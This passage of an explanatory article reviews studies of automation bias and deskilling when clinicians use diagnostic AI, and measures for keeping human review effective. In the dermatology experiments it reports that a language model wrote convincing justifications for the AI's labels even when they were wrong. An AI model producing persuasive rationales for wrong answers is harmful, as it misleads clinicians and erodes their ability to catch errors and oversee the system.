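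However, the two studies covered different situations, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If doctors just get used to waiting for the AI's box to appear, they may start searching properly again once they know it won't. For this reason, Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. And the Norwegian study left out growths under 5 millimetres, where AI tends to make the most difference.

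Long-term observation in Japan also found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Henry and East*, report that doctors with high detection rates kept up their improved performance in examinations without AI. Like the Polish doctors, they used AI in other examinations throughout, which makes the result more relevant to the Polish finding. But doctors may have improved with practice over the study's roughly three years, which could mask some deskilling.

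### Losing a skill and never learning it

An experienced doctor can lose a skill, whereas a trainee who always works with AI may never acquire it. Measuring the loss requires comparing the same doctor's unaided work before and after using AI, while finding out whether trainees fail to acquire the skill requires comparing people who trained with AI to people who trained without it. All the doctors in the Polish study had finished their training, so it provides no evidence about trainees.

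In another letter about it, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the software's boxes instead of searching the bowel systematically. That would leave them poorly prepared to find growths the software tends to miss. The problem could also be harder to correct, because a trainee has no earlier skill to recover.

The less experienced Norwegians, who had each performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found clearly more growths with AI. When the AI was removed, most of that improvement disappeared, after adjustment for the older patients in the last phase, so the AI seems to have helped these relative beginners without teaching them much.

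It is unclear whether the AI also held them back. They reached the last phase about 17 months after the first, on average, and we might expect doctors early in their careers to improve over that time even without AI, so the lack of improvement could mean that the AI slowed their learning. But Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who worked without AI throughout, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

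Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later independent work of six Polish endoscopists and found better results among those who had trained with AI. This is encouraging, and the opposite of what Levartovsky and Kopylov fear. With only six people, though, one or two talented trainees in the AI group could have produced this result even if training with AI made no difference.

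## Ways to keep the human check working

It will take years to learn whether AI weakens trainees' skills. In the meantime, a hospital can change what clinicians see on the screen, when they see it and what happens when they disagree with the AI. Researchers have tested several of these changes, but only on written cases or stored images, so the results don't show whether clinicians would catch more wrong readings in a working clinic. Support for two other measures, planting known errors and tracking how often staff overrule the program, comes mostly from argument and from experience outside medicine.

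### Warnings beside the answer

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a visible warning helps. They gave 72 physicians with training in AI six written cases, each with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation they could consult or ignore. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each case.

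According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models, including GPT-5.1 itself, each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three were 100% confident, and orange in between.

Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings affected scores only in the three cases with errors, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. In the team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed recommendations lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points across six cases, so the warnings may recover about half of that loss. Because half of the recommendations were sound, physicians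 who distrusted all of them would probably have lost points.

The planted errors may have made the light look more accurate than it is, because language models can probably spot a mistake that a person has inserted more easily than one they would make themselves. Suppose that 5 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the light turns red for 4 of those and for 10% of the correct ones. About 30% of red lights then mark a real error, which makes them worth a careful look. But the fifth error gets an orange or green light, which gives the physician more reason to accept it than if there were no light. The warnings require only a few extra model queries and a glance at the screen.

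A similar signal did not protect clinicians well in an experiment with knee scans. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked 200 MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. The screen showed the AI's diagnosis with a confidence level and a colour, and the researchers had warned the clinicians not to rely on low-confidence diagnoses. Accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI, which corrected 833 of the 8,000 diagnoses and misled clinicians in 132. When the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it, the clinician followed it about 24% of the time. This happened most often when the screen showed only 25% confidence. All 20 clinicians whom the researchers later interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

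### Withholding doubtful readings

If clinicians follow doubtful readings despite a warning, a hospital could hide those readings instead. In the knee study, the AI's output ran from 0 to 1, and near either end it corrected clinicians far more often than it misled them. Between about 0.10 and 0.88, the researchers' statistical model predicted more harm than help. Only 16 of the 200 scans fell in that range. The researchers calculated that hiding the AI's diagnosis for those 16 would have prevented 55 of the 132 misled diagnoses and lost 27 of the 833 corrections, reducing total mistakes from 290 to 265.

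That gain is modest and probably overestimated, because the researchers chose the zone and tested it on the same scans. They also assumed that a clinician who gets no AI reading for a scan would decide exactly as they would without any AI.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 American clinicians. Each clinician treated nine written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe and might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the AI scored each disease separately. One group saw every score, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each wrong score.

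When the AI was wrong, clinicians who saw its score made the correct treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% without AI. Withholding the score partly reversed this drop. But clinicians who saw a message instead of the score left more patients untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI at work. Perhaps they took the missing score as a sign that the disease was unlikely. In these patients, leaving a disease untreated may do more harm than giving an unnecessary treatment.

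The researchers used the known diagnoses, which no real system would have, to decide which scores to hide, so the program withheld every wrong score and very few correct ones. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, study a more realistic version, in which a second model selects which predictions to withhold. They focus particularly on groups of patients for whom the first model is less accurate. A hospital that adopts such a system should count untreated patients as well as wrong answers.

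### Explanations that persuade

Many developers hope that clinicians will catch more errors if the program explains its reading. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four displays in two experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first, 623 members of the public judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right on 10 of the 12. The table shows how many percentage points each display changed the participants' accuracy by.

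| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. So the explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more, without helping them tell correct readings from wrong ones. This is because the language model that wrote the text explanations was given the AI's label and justified it whether or not it was correct. For one harmless mole that the AI had labelled melanoma, the model wrote that one half did not match the other.

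A written explanation leads to higher average accuracy than the bare label whenever the AI is right on more than about 58% of images. Almost any useful program is right more often than that, so a developer who tests only average accuracy will choose the display that misleads people most when the program is wrong.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in 12 photographs. Wrong AI readings barely changed their accuracy, but this is weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that physicians resisted the AI's mistakes, because the physicians correctly diagnosed only 11.5% of cases on their own. If they were equally accurate on the images that the AI got wrong, the whole group would have given only about 44 correct answers that a wrong reading could have changed. Medical students followed the AI more than the physicians did on the same task, which is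 better evidence that expertise helps.

Physicians' accuracy improved least with written explanations and most with the label alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The written explanations did help physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely.

Radiology experiments also suggest that the type of explanation an AI gives affects physicians' accuracy. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* compares "local" explanations, which highlight part of the image, with "global" ones, which show similar past cases. With correct advice, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. With wrong advice, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. They were more likely to follow wrong advice when a language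 model listed several possible diagnoses, and they improved most when it set out its reasoning step by step, which gives a radiologist a specific step to reject if it contradicts the image.

### Answering before the AI does

A clinician who records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's reading has to examine the case first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, so they accepted fewer of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct readings. They took no longer overall and rarely changed their first answer. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

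In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared answering before the AI with answering after it, among 70 physicians who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered first and 85% when the AI did. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's answer first did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

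A hospital can keep an AI's second opinion independent by having the program store its reading before it receives the clinician's answer. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had answered first. The AI had apparently built its list around the physician's answer when it received that answer beforehand.

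In Xu's experiments, whether the human or the AI answered first made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The researchers still recommend that the human answer first, because more participants followed the AI throughout when its answer came first. That measure is unreliable for the physicians, though, because it counts anyone who was wrong on every case the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and had 11.5% accuracy would get two such cases wrong 78% of the time. The family doctors in Micocci's experiment answered first, but the AI's wrong readings still misled many of them.

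Recording the first answer also lets the hospital count how often clinicians change a correct answer to a wrong one, which it can't do if it stores only the final diagnosis.

### Telling doctors who is responsible

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether doctors check more carefully when they know who will answer for a mistake. Ninety-six doctors each diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answer if the advice differed. The groups received different statements about responsibility.

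| Statement about responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The doctor and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder appears when the doctor and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

Doctors who got the reminder correctly diagnosed about one more case in ten than those who got no statement (95% confidence interval, 0.4 to 2.1 cases). Making the doctor fully responsible had no detectable effect, so liability alone may not make doctors careful.

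The trial does not show that the reminder helped doctors catch the AI's errors, because Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right. Doctors in the reminder group revised their answers more than those with no statement, so they may have become more accurate by accepting good advice. But doctors who shared responsibility also revised more, and they had the lowest accuracy. Separate results for correct and incorrect advice would help to explain this.

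The paper's calibration scores and randomisation also need explaining. Liu and Wu define the calibration score as the gap between a doctor's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reminder group's average gap was 0.04. Since these doctors got 28% of cases wrong, they would have needed almost no confidence in their wrong answers and almost complete confidence in their right ones. Perhaps Liu and Wu calculated the score differently. They also describe simple randomisation, which would divide 96 doctors into four equal groups in fewer than 1 in 900 attempts.

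The reminder costs only a line of text, but doctors may start to ignore it after seeing it every day.

### Planting errors and counting overrules

Even with these measures, a hospital would not know whether its own reviewers are still catching errors. Airports test their luggage screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images. A skin clinic could similarly add fictitious patients to a dermatologist's daily list, using images of melanomas that DERM is known to have wrongly labelled benign. These images would make a more realistic test than swapped labels. The software would reveal that a patient was fictitious as soon as the dermatologist decided, so nobody would receive a letter by mistake.

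Suppose that the clinic wants its reviewers to catch 90% of errors and would intervene if one caught only 70%. If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance of exactly k misses among n planted cases is

C(n, k) × m^k × (1 − m)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. Adding up these chances shows how often the clinic would judge a reviewer wrongly.

| Planted cases | Clinic intervenes after | Reviewer who catches 90% fails | Reviewer who catches 70% passes |
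|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 or more misses | 7% | 38% |
| 20 | 4 or more misses | 13% | 11% |
| 40 | 8 or more misses | 4% | 6% |

Ten cases are too few, because more than a third of the weak reviewers would pass. With 40, the clinic would misjudge either kind of reviewer only about one time in 20. To compare the same reviewer before and after a change, such as a new version of the software, the clinic would need about 62 planted cases in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

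If a dermatologist reviews 40 benign readings a day and the clinic plants one wrong reading in every 50, collecting 40 results takes ten working weeks. Reviewing the planted cases takes 80 minutes in total, at two minutes each. If real errors occurred in 1 of every 200 readings, collecting 40 of them would take 40 weeks, even if the clinic learned about every miss.

Planting cases may also improve attention, because the reviewer sees an error in about 1 in 40 readings instead of 1 in 200. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that volunteers missed 30% of targets when 1% of images contained one, but 7% when half did. The measured catch rate may therefore overstate how well reviewers perform once the planting stops and errors become rarer. The rate will also be misleading if reviewers learn to recognise the planted images.

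Tracking how often reviewers overrule the program takes less work, because the software already records it, but the number is harder to interpret. Two dermatologists could each review 1,000 lesions that the program read as benign, 5 of which are cancers, and each overrule 40 readings. If one caught 4 of the cancers and the other caught 1, both would still have an overrule rate of 4%. A sudden drop from 4% to 1% would still be worth investigating. It could mean either better software or less careful checking, as could the fall in the share of heart tracings that doctors edited at Cedars-Sinai, and planted cases would help to tell which.

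### What the law requires and what juries punish

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. It does not specify what share of the system's errors they must catch. The knee experiment showed that awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

Doctors may also think about how a jury would view their decision. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on research by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two imaginary lawsuits, one over a brain bleed that a radiologist had missed and the other over a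 missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

In the brain bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI. The share rose to 72.9% when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had rejected its finding. It was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and about a third when participants also learned how often the AI's negative readings were wrong. In the chest case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

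These participants did not hear witnesses, receive a judge's instructions or discuss the case with other jurors, so a real trial could end differently. The radiologist was also wrong in every version, so the study measures the penalty for rejecting a correct AI finding, not for disagreeing with AI in general. A doctor who rightly overrules a false alarm does no harm and is unlikely to be sued.

Doctors don't know at the time which of the AI's findings are correct, so the safest legal choice may be to follow up every flag, even if that means unnecessary scans. They also have a reason to accept a reading of "normal", because having agreed with the AI may give them some legal protection if they miss a disease. If doctors respond to both incentives, the law will encourage the deference that the AI Act warns about.

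Radiologists who read the image before seeing the AI's output may face less legal risk when they reject a correct AI finding. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team reused the brain bleed case with 282 people, and in every version the radiologist rejected a correct AI finding. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's output visible, and 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it. According to AJMC (2026), the study leaves open whether a double reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

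In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, Bettelheim reports. It also wants developers to carry insurance and publish performance data. The data could help doctors defend a reasonable disagreement with the AI, since study participants were more lenient when they knew its error rate. Broad liability protection is riskier. It could relieve doctors of the pressure to follow every flag, but if it also covered doctors who accepted a wrong reading without reviewing it, they would have one less reason to check.

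### The case for removing the check

Some hospitals could respond to these difficulties by removing human review where it adds least. A nominal check takes up a specialist's time while catching few errors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 87% and did at least as well as the physicians who used it. DERM already discharges some patients without a dermatologist's review.

Limiting the review to doubtful cases could catch more errors in the same time, provided most of the errors are among those cases. Suppose a program labels 1,000 lesions benign, 5 of them wrongly, and a dermatologist has 400 minutes to review them. Spending 24 seconds on each lesion might catch 40% of the errors, or 2 cancers. Spending two minutes on each of the 200 lesions closest to the program's threshold for malignancy might catch 80% of the errors in that group. That would be 3.2 cancers on average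 if the group includes 4 of the 5, but only 0.8 if it includes 1.

In this example, the shorter list is safer only if it contains more than half of the program's errors, and the knee experiment suggests that it may not. The doubtful zone held just 8% of the scans and 42% of the misled diagnoses, so most of the misled diagnoses still lay outside it. A hospital would need to know where its own program's errors fall before it stopped reviewing the cases outside the list.

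Full automation may not be the best choice when radiologists have information about the patient that the AI lacks, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) point out in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In Xu's experiments, the AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but people did better when the symptoms were atypical or the image contained something unexpected. A program can assign high confidence to a wrong reading of such a case, so the case may never reach the list of doubtful ones. Human review can be valuable even when most checks change nothing. NICE's assessors estimated that a professional would catch three in five of the cancers that DERM misses.

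The strongest reason to keep some review is that programs can get worse without anyone noticing. A hospital that stops checking clear cases should use part of the time it saves to read a random sample of them and look up discharged patients in a cancer registry.
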